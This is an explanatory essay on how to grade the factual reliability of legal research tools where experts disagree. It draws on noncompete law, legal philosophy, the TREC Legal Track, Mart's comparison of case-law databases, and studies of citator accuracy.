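# Evaluating factual reliability where experts disagree: lessons from legal research tools

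## What makes an answer correct when experts disagree

An AI system is factually reliable to the extent that its statements are correct. Evaluators usually measure this with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions put to every system. They compare each response with an answer key, which lists the reference answer that graders treat as correct for each question. This works for facts such as the boiling point of zinc or the year of a treaty, but much less well in law and other interpretive fields, where experts who have read the same materials still give different answers.

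Lawyers have relied on search software for decades, and researchers have tested it repeatedly, so law offers unusually good evidence on the problem. The newest legal tools use language models, programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next word from patterns in a very large body of writing. Many of them add retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches a database of cases and statutes and the language model writes its answer from the retrieved passages. Retrieval can supply newer and more specific material than the model's training did, but an evaluator still has to decide what a correct answer would be.

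### One question about a job contract

An American worker asks, "Can my former employer enforce the noncompete clause I signed?" A noncompete clause bars someone who leaves a job from joining or starting a rival business.

Noncompete clauses are almost never enforceable in California. *Section 16600* of the California Business and Professions Code (2024) voids a contract to the extent that it restrains anyone from a lawful profession, trade or business, with narrow exceptions. Most other states enforce noncompetes if the period and geographical area are reasonable, according to the law firm Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025). Florida's law became more favorable to employers in 2025. Its new statute, which the National Law Review describes in *Noncompete Agreements* (2026), permits noncompetes of up to four years for employees who earn more than twice the annual wage in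 their county, and courts must presume those clauses enforceable.

The correct answer also depends on the date. Minnesota's ban on noncompetes covers agreements that employees signed on or after July 1, 2023, according to MNCPA, the state's society of certified public accountants, so it can cover one employee and not a colleague who signed an identical clause earlier. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, issued a rule in April 2024 to ban noncompetes nationwide. A federal court in Texas blocked the rule that August, and the FTC, under new leadership, later voted 3–1 to drop its appeal. The law firm Orrick (2026) reported that the agency formally removed the rule on February 12, 2026. A lawyer who told a client in May 2024 that a national ban was on its way gave a sound answer, but that answer would be wrong now.

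Lawyers can even disagree about which state's law applies. California amended its law in 2024 to cover noncompetes that workers signed in other states. An employee of DraftKings relied on that amendment, while the company relied on Massachusetts law. A federal appeals court sided with DraftKings, but according to the National Law Review, how far the amendment reaches is still unsettled. Lawyers can also disagree wherever the test is reasonableness. One may find a limit of eighteen months and fifty miles reasonable for a regional sales manager while a colleague does not.

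An answer key that lists "no" for the worker's question would be correct in California but wrong in most of the country. Changing the answer to "it depends" is hardly better, because a tool that routinely hedges would then receive full credit.

The question left open the *jurisdiction*, the territory or court system whose law governs. An *authority* is a statute, regulation or court decision cited for a legal proposition, and it is *controlling* if the court in question must follow it. A California Supreme Court decision on section 16600 is controlling for every trial judge in California but for none in Florida. Much controlling authority is *precedent*, meaning earlier decisions that later courts follow. *Bramble Bush*, Karl Llewellyn's lectures for law students, traces this practice to the idea that a court decides each case "as one instance under a general rule". Llewellyn added that people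 can plan around a court that repeats itself, even if its earlier judges were foolish. An authority is *good law* on a given date if no court has overruled it, no legislature has repealed it and nothing else has deprived it of force. The *answer date*, the date as of which someone must answer, is therefore part of the question.

### Four reasons for a split among experts

Suppose ten employment lawyers answer the worker's question and split six to four. Evaluators often summarise such splits with an agreement coefficient, which measures how far raters agree beyond chance. A coefficient of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. A low value shows that the experts disagree but doesn't explain why, and there are at least four different explanations.

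Some of the lawyers may simply have made a mistake, as specialists do even in print. The National Law Review survey cites "RCW §§ 49.62.005 – .900" for Oregon's wage threshold for noncompetes, but RCW stands for the Revised Code of Washington. Anyone who looks up the citation can see the error, and the specialist who made it would presumably concede it at once.

The lawyers' answers may also differ because the question left out relevant facts. The worker gave no state, signing date, salary or occupation, and each lawyer assumed these without saying so. Six may have pictured a software engineer in Texas and four a nurse in Massachusetts, where a separate statute protects nurses. They would then be answering different questions, not disagreeing about the law. Missing facts can matter under Minnesota's ban too, because the Minnesota Statutes (2024) exempt certain agreements that business partners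 make when they expect to dissolve the business.

The law itself may be unsettled, because no controlling court has ruled or because courts of equal rank have reached opposite rulings. The scope of California's 2024 amendment is one example. Experts who knew every fact about the worker would still disagree about it, though a decision from a high enough court might quickly settle the question.

Last, the answer may depend on a value judgment. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) points out that legislators often choose words such as "reasonable", "fair" or "unconscionable" to leave the decision to judges. A high court ruling leaves less room to argue about such a word, but it doesn't settle every case, because the next worker will have a different job, employer and non-compete radius. Two lawyers may agree on all the facts and precedents and still weigh a worker's freedom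 against an employer's investment differently.

An evaluator can remove the first two causes of disagreement. Experts usually correct plain mistakes once they see one another's authorities, and asking them to write down their assumptions shows what the question should have specified. If informed experts still give different answers after seeing the same materials, the question is contested. That disagreement is a fact about the law, so the evaluator has to measure and report it rather than hide it by forcing a consensus. The causes are seldom easy to separate, since a lawyer in the minority may be mistaken or may hold a view that courts will later accept, but even a rough sorting is better than treating every disagreement as error.

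Research outside law supports the view that some disagreement will not go away. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) reviews work on natural language inference, a task in which people judge whether one sentence follows from another. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) found that disagreement on many items persisted even with more judgments and more context. Jiang and de Marneffe (2022) traced such disagreement to uncertain meaning, annotators' individual assumptions and artifacts of the task. Their categories fit the legal ones only loosely, because no supreme court can settle the meaning of an ordinary sentence with a ruling.

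Limiting a benchmark to questions with agreed answers can overstate a tool's reliability. *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026) tested language-processing methods on French court decisions. The methods had to find passages that rely on a legal provision without citing it, and they tended to fail on the cases where legal experts disagreed. Leaving out those cases would have made the methods look better than they were, whatever the cause of the failures. The paper treats genuine ambiguity as one possible explanation but does not claim to have proved it.

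### Whether a hard case has a right answer

Legal philosophers have argued for more than a century about what explains the disagreement that remains. *The Order of Physical Law* (2025) distinguishes two possibilities. Either a correct answer exists but nobody can be sure of it, or the law fixes no answer until a court decides.

H. L. A. Hart, the English philosopher of law, gave the dispute its standard example. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argued that general words must have a "core of settled meaning", or people could not communicate rules, and that around the core lies a "penumbra of debatable cases" where the word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to. In these cases,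 a judge can deduce what follows if a toy car is a vehicle, but cannot deduce whether to classify it as one. The judge has to choose, and a rational choice takes account of the rule's social aims. Hart later called this feature of language open texture, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) quotes his description of the judge's task as "a fresh choice between open alternatives".

On Hart's view, a grader needs two procedures. Questions in the core can have a single reference answer. On questions in the penumbra, a response is wrong if it presents any outcome as dictated by the rule. Hart also described a mistake that graders could easily make. A judge lists three features of a standard vehicle (it runs on land, carries a person and propels itself) and applies the list everywhere, without asking what the rule is for. The judge then counts an electric toy car as a vehicle but not a bicycle.

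Lon Fuller, the Harvard lawyer who answered Hart, thought even the core was less secure than this. He took Hart to be treating interpretation as a matter of what individual words refer to. As Schauer (2008) recounts, Fuller asked about a truck "in perfect working order" that serves as a war memorial in the park. The truck is certainly a vehicle in ordinary talk, but Fuller held that nobody could tell whether the rule covers it without consulting the rule's purpose. A benchmark author who marks a question as settled because its wording looks plain may therefore be wrong, and only people who know what the rule is for are likely to notice.

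Ronald Dworkin, Hart's successor at Oxford, denied that disagreement about the law leaves judges to choose an answer. In *No Right Answer?* (Dworkin, 1978), he imagined a statute that makes "sacrilegious contracts" invalid. One party sues to enforce a contract signed on a Sunday, and the community is deeply divided over whether Sunday contracts are sacrilegious. Lawyers talk as if the contract must be either valid or invalid, and Dworkin thought they might well be right. People also disagree about whether Richard III murdered the princes in the Tower, but nobody concludes that there is no fact of the matter. The lack of a demonstrable answer would show that there is no answer only if all true propositions could be demonstrated, and Dworkin saw no good reason to accept that premise.

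Dworkin held that a proposition of law is true, even if it cannot be demonstrated, when the best justification of the settled law supports it better than its opposite. The best justification is the one that fits more of the settled law and is sounder as political morality. He compared law to a game in which scholars discuss David Copperfield as if he were a real person. Many questions about David have no answer if the scholars may assert only what Dickens wrote or implied, but most have one if they may also assert whatever best explains what he wrote. Dworkin thought law resembled the second version of the game, and that in a developed legal system an exact tie on fit would be "so rare as to be exotic".

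Dworkin's claim is about what is true, but a grader also needs a way to identify the true answer. Dworkin conceded that competent participants might reasonably disagree about which account fits better, and he expected no example of a tied case to convince all lawyers. So even if he was right, an evaluator has no independent way to look up the answer to a contested question, and one eminent expert's opinion does not settle it. His argument also implies that disagreement does not prove the competing answers are equally good, so a grader who gives every position the same credit assumes what Dworkin denied. He also pointed to cases where the law openly grants discretion, such as a crime that carries three to five years in prison. In such cases the range is the correct answer, and a response that names a single figure as legally required is wrong.

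The legal realists, a mainly American school, started from what courts do. Their forerunner Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a judge in Massachusetts, defined law in *The Path of the Law* (1897) as "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". He mocked the idea that dissenting judges have got their sums wrong and would agree if they took more trouble, and he saw a choice between competing interests behind the logical form of a judgment. Llewellyn (1950), in *Remarks on the Theory of Appellate Decision*, counted 26 ways one good state court handled its own precedents in a single day's opinions, and called all of them correct. He also set out pairs of opposing rules for reading statutes, each rule backed by respectable authority. He wrote that on a disputed issue "the available correct answers are two, three, or ten", and that what matters is which one the court will select and why.

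A grader who follows Holmes would treat a legal answer as a forecast and check it against later rulings. One who follows Llewellyn would accept several answers and also ask which one the court is likely to choose. Neither approach makes every answer acceptable. Hart made this point against the more extreme realists: "even if there are borderlines, there must first be lines." Llewellyn thought that in about six in ten appeals the court sees the sense of the case so clearly that lining up the authorities is nearly automatic. This was an experienced reader's estimate, with no published count to support it. But the everyday questions people put to a research tool are presumably easier than appeals, so the share with a clear answer is probably higher.

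Much grading therefore doesn't require settling this debate. These writers all accept that competent lawyers answer many questions alike, and an ordinary answer key works for those. The debate matters when a response gives a confident answer to a contested question. Hart would fault the confidence, Dworkin would ask for the argument behind the answer, and Holmes would wait to see how a court ruled.

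Graders can check parts of a legal analysis even when they cannot check its conclusion. *Closing the Loop* (2026) argues that this holds for open-textured analysis, where a grader can verify three things: whether the argument addresses every factor the legal test requires, whether it takes them in the right order, and whether the steps between them are valid. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* is more pessimistic, arguing that words like "reasonable" do not break down into well-defined factors. Both can be right about different questions. When courts have listed the factors, as they often do for noncompetes, a grader can tell whether a response left one out. Without such a list, a checklist would repeat the mistake of the judge who decided what counts as a vehicle from three features.

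### When the recorded outcome could have been different

A judgment names a winner, but court records can still be uncertain for reasons unrelated to open texture. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2025) separates legal indeterminacy, the philosophers' worry that legal rules fail to yield a single answer, from label indeterminacy, which concerns the data. A label is the outcome attached to a case in a dataset. It is indeterminate when someone's intervention shaped the outcome and nobody can know what would have happened otherwise. If the parties settle, there is no judgment to record. If the loser accepts a judgment, no one learns whether a higher court would have reversed it. Either problem can occur without the other. A case under clear law may settle, and a very hard case may go to the highest court and leave a firm label.

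Steging and Zbiegień tested how much this matters with fair-trial cases from the European Court of Human Rights. A Chamber of seven judges hears most cases, and a few go on to a Grand Chamber of 17, whose decisions are final. The dataset held 5,902 Chamber cases and only 191 Grand Chamber cases. They took the Grand Chamber's rulings as correct and trained the same kind of model with nine treatments of the Chamber cases. One treatment accepted the Chamber's outcome, one discarded all Chamber cases, one kept only the unanimous ones, and one recorded a violation if even one judge had voted for it. For one ordinary case, the average predicted score for a violation ran from 0.02 to 0.93 depending on the treatment.

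The models predicted poorly and the test set had only 34 Grand Chamber cases, so the experiment cannot show which treatment is best. It does show that a labeling decision many builders of legal datasets make without comment can reverse a system's output. The same decision can also reverse the grade an answer receives, so an evaluator who takes reference answers from past cases should record which court ruled and whether anyone appealed.

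In the worker's noncompete question, for example, the FTC's national ban is certainly not in force, but it is less certain whether the agency had the power to issue it. District courts held that it did not, and the FTC abandoned its appeal after its leadership changed, so the appeals court will not rule in that case.

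## Measuring whether a search tool finds the relevant cases

Most legal research tools begin with a search. If a search about a worker's noncompete clause misses the leading decision in that worker's state, a language model that writes its answer from the results can't use the decision, and a lawyer who reads the results may never learn that it exists. So an evaluator has to grade the search as well as the answer.

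A search's *precision* is the share of the returned items that are relevant, and its *recall* is the share of the relevant items that it returned. Suppose a database holds 40 relevant cases on noncompetes for sales staff, and a search returns ten cases, eight of them relevant. The search's precision is 80% (8 of 10) and its recall is 20% (8 of 40).

Anyone can measure precision by reading the ten cases the tool returned. Measuring recall also requires the total number of relevant cases in the database, which is 40 in this invented example. In a real search nobody knows that total, because finding it would mean reading the whole database with the question in mind.

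### Pooling

Evaluators usually use pooling to avoid having to judge every item in the database. They put the same question to several tools, merge the results, and ask graders to judge only the merged set. They then treat the relevant items in this pool as if they were all the relevant items in the database.

Suppose three tools together find 60 relevant cases, and one of them finds 30. That tool's pooled recall is 50%. If all three missed another 40 relevant cases, the total is 100 and the tool's true recall is 30%. The comparison among the three tools still holds, because counting the missed cases lowers every tool's recall by the same proportion. But a buyer who takes the 50% to mean that the tool finds half of all relevant cases would greatly overestimate its recall.

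Pooling is also unfair to tools tested after the pool is built. Suppose a fourth tool finds 30 of the 60 relevant cases in the pool, plus 20 of the 40 that the other tools missed. If the evaluator counts those 20 as irrelevant because graders never judged them, as many evaluators do, the fourth tool also scores 50% on recall, and its precision falls. Once graders judge its results too, the pool grows to 80 relevant cases. The fourth tool's recall rises to 62.5%, and the first tool's falls to 37.5% even though that tool hasn't changed. A vendor that pools only its own tool's results will always report recall of 100%, because the pool can't include any relevant case the tool missed.

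Blair (1996), in *STAIRS Redux*, calls the pooled figure "relative recall" and complains that it rewards lazy evaluators, because someone who makes little effort to find missed documents reports high recall and is "continually the bearer of good news". Blair's example is Tenopir's study of searches in a collection of *Harvard Business Review* articles, in which full-text searches retrieved an average of 3.5 relevant articles and searches by assigned subject terms retrieved 1.2. If the collection held 50 relevant articles per search, both methods missed more than 90% of them, and the difference between the methods hardly matters.

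### A search for the missing documents

Blair and Maron (1985) looked for relevant documents that searches had missed in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*. They tested STAIRS, an IBM program that found documents by the words in them, on just under 40,000 documents from a lawsuit over the construction of San Francisco's BART railway. The two main defense lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Paralegals turned the requests into queries, and the lawyers read the results and asked the paralegals to search again. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that it had found more than 75% of the relevant documents, the minimum the lawyers had said they needed for the defense.

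The researchers then had to estimate how many relevant documents remained. A random sample of the whole collection was useless because so few documents were relevant to any one request. Blair reports that such a sample turned up none. They instead sampled where missed documents were likely to be. For a query that required four terms, for instance, they looked at documents that contained only three of them. The lawyers judged these documents without knowing that their own searches had not retrieved them.

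For the 40 requests that the researchers scored, precision averaged 79% and recall averaged 20%. Recall on individual requests ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%. The 20% average is an upper bound because the researchers sampled only part of the collection, and any relevant documents in the rest would lower it.

The searches failed mainly because people describe the same thing in different words. The lawyers wanted everything about a certain accident, but people who might have been to blame for it tended to call it an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". A search for "trap correction" missed documents that called it the "wire warp", the "shunt correction system" or the "Roman circle method". The researchers spent more than 40 hours tracing these names and stopped because they ran out of time.

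Newer software can match meanings as well as words, so the 20% figure is weak evidence of how a current tool would perform. The gap between the 75% that the lawyers believed they had found and the 20% that the researchers measured is more likely to carry over. Four in five of the documents the lawyers saw were useful, and nothing on the screen showed how many others they had missed. Gerard Salton, a leading researcher on search, objected that low recall was typical of working systems and that STAIRS had done well. Even if he was right, the lawyers still overestimated how much they had found. According to Blair, a later study by Dabney found similarly poor results for full-text searches of case law, where critics had expected the language to be more predictable than in office correspondence.

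The test took eight people six months and cost almost half a million dollars, which largely explains why pooling is still the norm.

### Assessors and appeals at TREC

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), where research groups and companies test search methods on shared collections. From 2006 to 2011, its Legal Track dealt with discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over documents that the other requests. *Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track* (Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2009) describes an exercise in which eleven teams searched 569,034 email messages from the bankrupt energy company Enron for documents that matched seven requests. For each request, a senior lawyer called the Topic Authority decided what counted as relevant, and each team could question that lawyer for up to ten hours.

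Instead of relying on a pool, the organizers sampled messages that every team had returned, messages that only some had returned, and messages that none had returned. This allows a fair estimate of recall, but not a very exact one. For a request about certain commodity deals, the organizers sampled 1,927 of the 562,971 messages that no team had returned, so each sampled message stood for roughly 300 messages. They estimated that 1,524 messages were relevant in total, so one wrong judgment in that sample could shift the total by about a fifth. The best team's estimated recall was 78%, with a 95% confidence interval from 48% to 100%.

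Reviewers often marked documents relevant by mistake. Law students, other volunteers and professional reviewers assessed 49,285 documents, and the teams could appeal any decision to the Topic Authority. Grossman and Cormack (2012), in *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*, count 2,976 appeals, of which 2,652 succeeded. The Topic Authorities reversed only about 6% of all decisions, but they reversed 29% of the "relevant" decisions, compared with fewer than 3% of the "not relevant" ones. Recall depends on the short list of relevant documents, and the teams' scores changed dramatically after the appeals.

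Appeals correct only the grades that someone challenges. Teams appealed very little on one request, and Hedin and colleagues judged the scores for it unreliable. On another, appeals exposed a reviewer who had marked 64% of a batch as relevant when other reviewers averaged 9%. The reviewer had apparently misunderstood which request the batch was for, and the organizers threw the batch out. Teams that appealed more of their disagreements also gained more from the process, though they may simply have understood the requests better. Even so, an evaluator who lets vendors contest grades should have someone recheck a random sample of the uncontested ones.

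When assessors disagree about relevance, the tools' scores can change a lot while their ranking stays the same, and a buyer may care only about the ranking. *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) treats a single expert's grades as subjective and repeats, on newer collections, a test Ellen Voorhees devised in 2000 to measure how stable rankings are when assessors disagree. The paper also raises the concern that researchers keep refining their systems against the same few public collections as these age, which may bias the rankings further. Reusing a published set of legal questions carries the same risk.

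### Fifty searches in six databases

Susan Nevelow Mart, a law librarian at the University of Colorado, produced the best-known comparison of search tools for case law. For *The Algorithm as a Human Artifact* (2017), she ran 50 searches in each of Casetext, Fastcase, Google Scholar, Lexis Advance, Ravel and Westlaw. She limited each search to the published decisions of a particular federal court or group of courts, so the six tools searched almost identical sets of cases. Research assistants read the top ten results from each database for each search, 3,000 in all.

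The searches were plain strings of keywords, such as "special relationship constitutional duty protect public from crime". The assistants had a short statement of the legal problem behind each search. They counted a case as relevant if a lawyer would keep it for a closer look because it could help with that problem in some way, even by analogy. Even under this broad definition, most of the databases returned more irrelevant cases than relevant ones.

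| Database | Relevant, top ten | Relevant, top five |
|---|---|---|
| Westlaw | 67.0% | 77.6% |
| Lexis Advance | 57.0% | 64.4% |
| Fastcase | 44.7% | 49.2% |
| Google Scholar | 44.6% | 46.0% |
| Ravel | 40.5% | 43.8% |
| Casetext | 39.7% | 45.0% |

The databases also returned different cases. On average, about 40% of the cases in a database's top ten appeared in no other database's top ten, 25% appeared in two databases, 15% in three and 9.5% in four. The Harvard Library Innovation Lab, writing about the study in 2023, added that 72% of the cases were unique when comparing only Lexis and Westlaw.

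The article is inconsistent about how many cases appeared in five or six databases. According to its introduction, about 7% of cases appeared in all six, and ABA Journal's *Results may vary in legal research databases*, which Mart wrote for practicing lawyers in 2018, repeats that figure. The results section gives slightly less than 7% "in five databases and in six databases", which could be the share for the two groups together or for each. Neither reading brings the total to 100%, because the other groups leave 10.5% for these two. It is safe to say that at most about 7% of cases appeared in all six.

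These figures measure precision and overlap. The study did not measure recall, although people often cite it as proof that databases miss cases. One search returned between 25 and 1,730 cases depending on the database, so a case absent from one database's top ten might have been eleventh on its list. That case is effectively missing for a lawyer who stops after the first page, but software that passes 50 results to a language model might still include it.

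When the tools overlap so little that each new one adds relevant cases the others did not return, the pool of results is probably still far from complete. An evaluator can check this with little effort by adding the tools one at a time and counting the new relevant cases each contributes.

The study grew out of one search, "right to receive information", which Mart ran in four databases in 2013 and again in 2016. Google Scholar returned the same ten cases in a different order. Westlaw returned three new cases, Lexis seven and Fastcase ten. Only three of those 20 cases were decided after the first search, so the other 17 had been available in 2013 and the software had ranked them lower. Mart warned against drawing statistical conclusions from one search, but it shows that results can change over time, so test results should be reported with their dates. The main data are from 2015, and all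 six providers had since changed their algorithms, according to a clarification in the ABA Journal, so the table above is not a sound basis for choosing a database today.

### How far legal reviewers can agree

Each of the five research assistants coded ten searches alone, and all five coded the same five additional searches so that Mart could measure how well they agreed. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was .50. Mart called this moderate and argued that legal reviewers probably can't be expected to do better, because judging relevance is so subjective. If so, an evaluator could stop trying to improve the grading.

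TREC seems at first to support the claim. In 2006 its organizers gave a second assessor 25 relevant and 25 nonrelevant documents from each topic. OrcaTec (2009), a company that sold document-review software, puts the agreement between the two assessors at about 76%. With half the documents relevant, chance would produce 50% agreement, so the chance-corrected agreement is about .52. The coefficients are not quite the same kind, but the figures are very close.

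But plain mistakes can produce figures like these, as Grossman and Cormack demonstrated with a game. They showed eleven people, mostly well-known lawyers and judges, 25 drawings of the letter T and asked which were taller than they were wide. Every answer could be checked with a ruler, yet some pairs of players agreed on as few as 12% of the letters. The best player got 96% right and the worst 48%. Someone who saw only the agreement rates might have thought the question was subjective.

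They then went back to the TREC appeals. For each request they took up to 50 documents of each kind on which the Topic Authority had overruled the first reviewer, and judged each one clearly relevant, clearly not relevant or arguable. They had expected most to be arguable, but found that only about 5% were. The Topic Authority was clearly right on nearly 90% and clearly wrong on about 5%. One reviewer had accepted an email containing the phrase "rip it to shreds" as relevant to a request about shredding documents. Another had counted an email about baseball as one about football. An email about deleting spare copies of a credit list was among the arguable ones.

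This is good evidence that much disagreement is plain error, but it has weaknesses. Both researchers had worked on the TREC exercise, as they acknowledge, and they did not examine failed appeals or decisions that nobody appealed. Most awkwardly, their own results show that the share of arguable documents depends partly on who judges them. Grossman, who had been the Topic Authority for one request, looked again at ten documents without seeing the earlier decisions. Cormack had found nine of them arguable and one wrongly decided. Grossman confirmed five of the original decisions, reversed three and called two arguable. Of the nine documents Cormack had found arguable, Grossman thought eight were clear.

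Mart's claim is still too strong. The .50 figure comes from research assistants who lacked specialist knowledge of each subject and worked from a brief statement of the problem and a very elastic definition of relevance. No senior lawyer reviewed their disagreements, some of which were probably mistakes that a second review would have corrected. The TREC results don't show that a first reading will produce high agreement either, since those reviewers had detailed guidelines and still misjudged many of the relevant documents. They do support a process in which someone with authority over the question defines relevance and then corrects the errors.

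It is unclear how much that would raise agreement on case law. Whether a decision about a nurse's noncompete helps a sales representative "by analogy" leaves more room for opinion than whether an email mentions shredding, which is close to a question of fact. The share of disagreements that are arguable is therefore likely to be higher than 5%. Before blaming disagreements on subjectivity, an evaluator can have a senior lawyer label a sample of them, with "arguable" as one of the options.

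### Two leading cases or eight marginal ones

Mart conceded that the percentage of relevant results may not be the best measure. A search with only two relevant cases in ten results may serve a researcher better than one with eight, if those two are the most important in the field and the other search missed them. The first search scores 20% and the second 80%, but the first would score higher if each leading case counted more than four times as much as a marginal one.

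The concession is plainly right for the worker in California, because a search that misses a controlling state supreme court decision on section 16600 can't make up for it with eight trial court rulings. The concession is less convincing for a specialist who already knows the leading cases and wants a recent ruling on an eighteen-month ban for a sales representative. The evaluator should decide which user the test represents and set the weights before seeing any results.

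The share of documents a search finds can depend on whether all relevant documents count or only the highly relevant ones. In another part of the 2009 TREC exercise, teams searched almost seven million scanned documents from tobacco companies, and assessors marked some of the relevant ones as highly relevant. For comparison, Hedin and colleagues included the keyword query that the two sides in each mock lawsuit had negotiated. On average, it found about 4% of all the relevant documents but 14% of the highly relevant ones.

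Reporting one figure for all relevant cases and another for leading cases avoids having to defend an exact weight for the leading ones. The lawyers in Blair and Maron's study wanted at least 75% of the relevant documents and, as Blair later added, 100% of the vital ones. A separate score for leading cases also helps when there is no complete list of relevant cases. An expert in noncompete law can probably name the handful of decisions that any competent brief would cite, and recall on those decisions can be measured without a pool. But this requires an expert for every question, which Mart could not arrange for 50 searches.

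Experts may also name different cases. The Harvard Library Innovation Lab describes research at the University of Cincinnati on antitrust decisions about market power. Westlaw or Lexis returned the classic cases, while a statistical map of the language in the decisions turned up others less famous but influential among practitioners. A list written only by professors might omit those, so at least one contributor should litigate in that field.

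## Checking whether a precedent still holds

A search can mislead a lawyer by returning a leading case on noncompetes that a later court has overruled, because the text of the old opinion doesn't change. Lawyers check for this in a *citator*, a service that lists the later cases citing a decision and labels how they treated it. *Negative treatment* means a later court overruled, limited, criticized or declined to follow the decision.

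*Yellow Flag Fever* (Kirschenfeld, 2016) recounts that about two centuries ago the American judge Joseph Story suggested marking tables of cases with letters such as O for overruled and D for doubted. Frank Shepard, a publishing salesman, made a business of citation lists in the 1870s, according to LexisNexis' *Shepard's Outshines KeyCite as Reliable Citation Service for Legal Research*. LexisNexis now owns Shepard's. Its main rival, KeyCite, arrived on Westlaw in the 1990s, and Bloomberg Law offers a third citator, BCite. Research on citators gives good reasons not to use Shepard's and KeyCite labels as reference answers when grading an AI tool, even though American lawyers widely trust both services.

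### From a citation to a colored flag

A citator starts with a list of every later opinion that cites the case. Compiling the list is mostly mechanical, though services differ in which unpublished opinions they include.

An editor or a program must then decide whether each later opinion affected the earlier one. Spriggs and Hansford explain in *The U.S. Supreme Court's Incorporation and Interpretation of Precedent* that Shepard's doesn't count a bare citation as treatment. The later opinion has to contain specific language that affects the earlier case.

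The next step is the label, which describes how a later court treated the case. In Shepard's terms, a later court "criticized" a case if it disagreed with the reasoning or result, even if it had no power to change the case's standing. It "distinguished" the case if the facts differed or called for a different application of the law. It "questioned" the case if an intervening event, such as another court's ruling, put the case's validity in doubt. Some labels require substantial legal analysis to assign, such as the one in LexisNexis' *Shepards Editorial Phrases Alphabetical List* for cases that an earlier decision has "effectively, but not explicitly" overruled.

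Last, the citator turns its labels into a warning signal. Shepard's uses red, orange and yellow for negative treatment, and KeyCite uses only red and yellow flags. The signal applies to the whole opinion, even if a later court rejected only one of several points the opinion decided.

Even when a legal research tool finds the right citation, its label can leave out what a lawyer most needs to know. *Brandenburger v. Thompson*, a 1974 federal appeals decision, allowed courts to award legal fees to people whose lawsuits enforced important public policies. The Supreme Court then rejected that theory for federal courts. In 1975 a trial court in Ohio listed *Brandenburger* among the decisions that had accepted the theory, and reported the Supreme Court's ruling. KeyCite labeled this "disagreed with by" and Shepard's labeled it "questioned by". Kirschenfeld considered only the Shepard's label accurate,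 since the Ohio court was describing a change in the law and not expressing its own disagreement. That seems right, but neither label shows that the Supreme Court had rejected the rule.

### What counts as an accurate citator

A citator can miss a citing case, give it the wrong label, or raise a flag that has no basis. Missed cases are the hardest for a user to notice. Labeling a case "criticized" instead of "questioned" rarely matters, but labeling it "distinguished" instead of "overruled" could lead a lawyer to lose a case. A groundless flag mostly wastes time, as LLRX's *Is it a "Good" Case?* points out, provided the researcher reads the flagged case. An AI tool that automatically drops flagged cases would discard good authority without the user knowing.

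Researchers have disagreed about which of these citator errors to count. William Taylor, comparing KeyCite and Shepard's in 2000, defined accuracy as correctly identifying "all citing opinions that have a negative effect" on a case's validity or persuasiveness. Kirschenfeld objected that this is closer to recall. A citator that flagged every citation would find all the negative ones but would be useless. Taylor and other early reviewers advised lawyers to use both services. Jane Morris and Daniel Dabney published the vendors' replies to Taylor in the same journal that year.

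Political scientists wanted to use Shepard's labels as data on how courts change the law, so they needed to know whether its editors applied the labels consistently. Spriggs and Hansford tested this in *Measuring Legal Change* (2000) and found the coding "quite reliable", though reliability varied notably between labels. They also warned that features of Shepard's rules could affect whether the labels measure what a researcher wants to measure. Editors at one company can follow their rules very consistently and still reach different results from editors at another company with different rules.

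Kirschenfeld tested whether the labels fit the opinions, using 116 cases that KeyCite had flagged yellow because of a statement in an unrelated later case. For 31 of them, Shepard's and KeyCite identified the same later case as the most negative. They gave it the same or nearly the same label in 14 of the 31. Kirschenfeld read the opinions for the other 17 and judged 11 of Shepard's labels and 9 of KeyCite's to be accurate.

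A lead of two cases in 17 is very weak evidence of which service is better, and Kirschenfeld accepted that the results were not conclusive. KeyCite also published no definitions of its labels, so Kirschenfeld had to write the definitions used to grade it. The sample also lowers both scores because it contains only the cases where the services differed. If the 14 matching labels were all correct, Shepard's was right in 25 of 31 cases (81%) and KeyCite in 23 (74%), compared with 65% and 53% of the 17 cases where they differed.

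### Hellyer's 357 citing relationships

Paul Hellyer, a librarian at William & Mary Law School, published a much larger comparison in 2018. It began with 73 decisions that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, published in January 1984. Each pair of a decision and a later case citing it counted as one citing relationship, and Hellyer collected all 357 that Shepard's, KeyCite or BCite had labeled negative. Hellyer read the later opinions and compared them with the labels.

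All three citators labeled the treatment negative in only 53 of the 357 relationships, or 15%. They assigned the same type of negative treatment in 40, or 11%.

Disagreement alone doesn't show which citator is wrong, so the comparison with Hellyer's own reading is more useful. Legal Tech Monitor's *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite* (2026) gives overall failure rates of 33% for Shepard's, 38% for KeyCite and 72% for BCite. A failure is negative treatment that the citator omitted, labeled positive or neutral, or described incorrectly. Shepard's and KeyCite differ by about 20 relationships at most, all from one court's output in one month, which is too little evidence to rank those two.

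The combined rate also mixes serious and trivial errors. LLRX's review reports that many of the omitted cases were unpublished, which may matter less to lawyers, and that the citators had more trouble interpreting citing cases than finding them. The US Supreme Court later overruled four decisions in the sample. Every citator mislabeled at least one of those overrulings, and one citator mislabeled three. Some of these mistakes caused other citing cases to be mislabeled. Four decisions are too few to estimate an error rate, but citators are meant to prevent such errors, and BCite's rivals did not clearly make fewer of them.

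Hellyer showed the results to all three vendors before publication, and the article answers some of their criticisms. It also answers the possible objection that the conflicts are just differences of opinion. Hellyer noted that the citators present their results as fact and had marked none of these relationships as open to interpretation. Hellyer argued that if nobody can resolve the conflicts objectively, the labels are just opinions, and that citators can't be both reliable and idiosyncratic. Filevine's *Open Letter to Users of Westlaw and LexisNexis* (2026), which promotes a competing product, quotes this reply at length.

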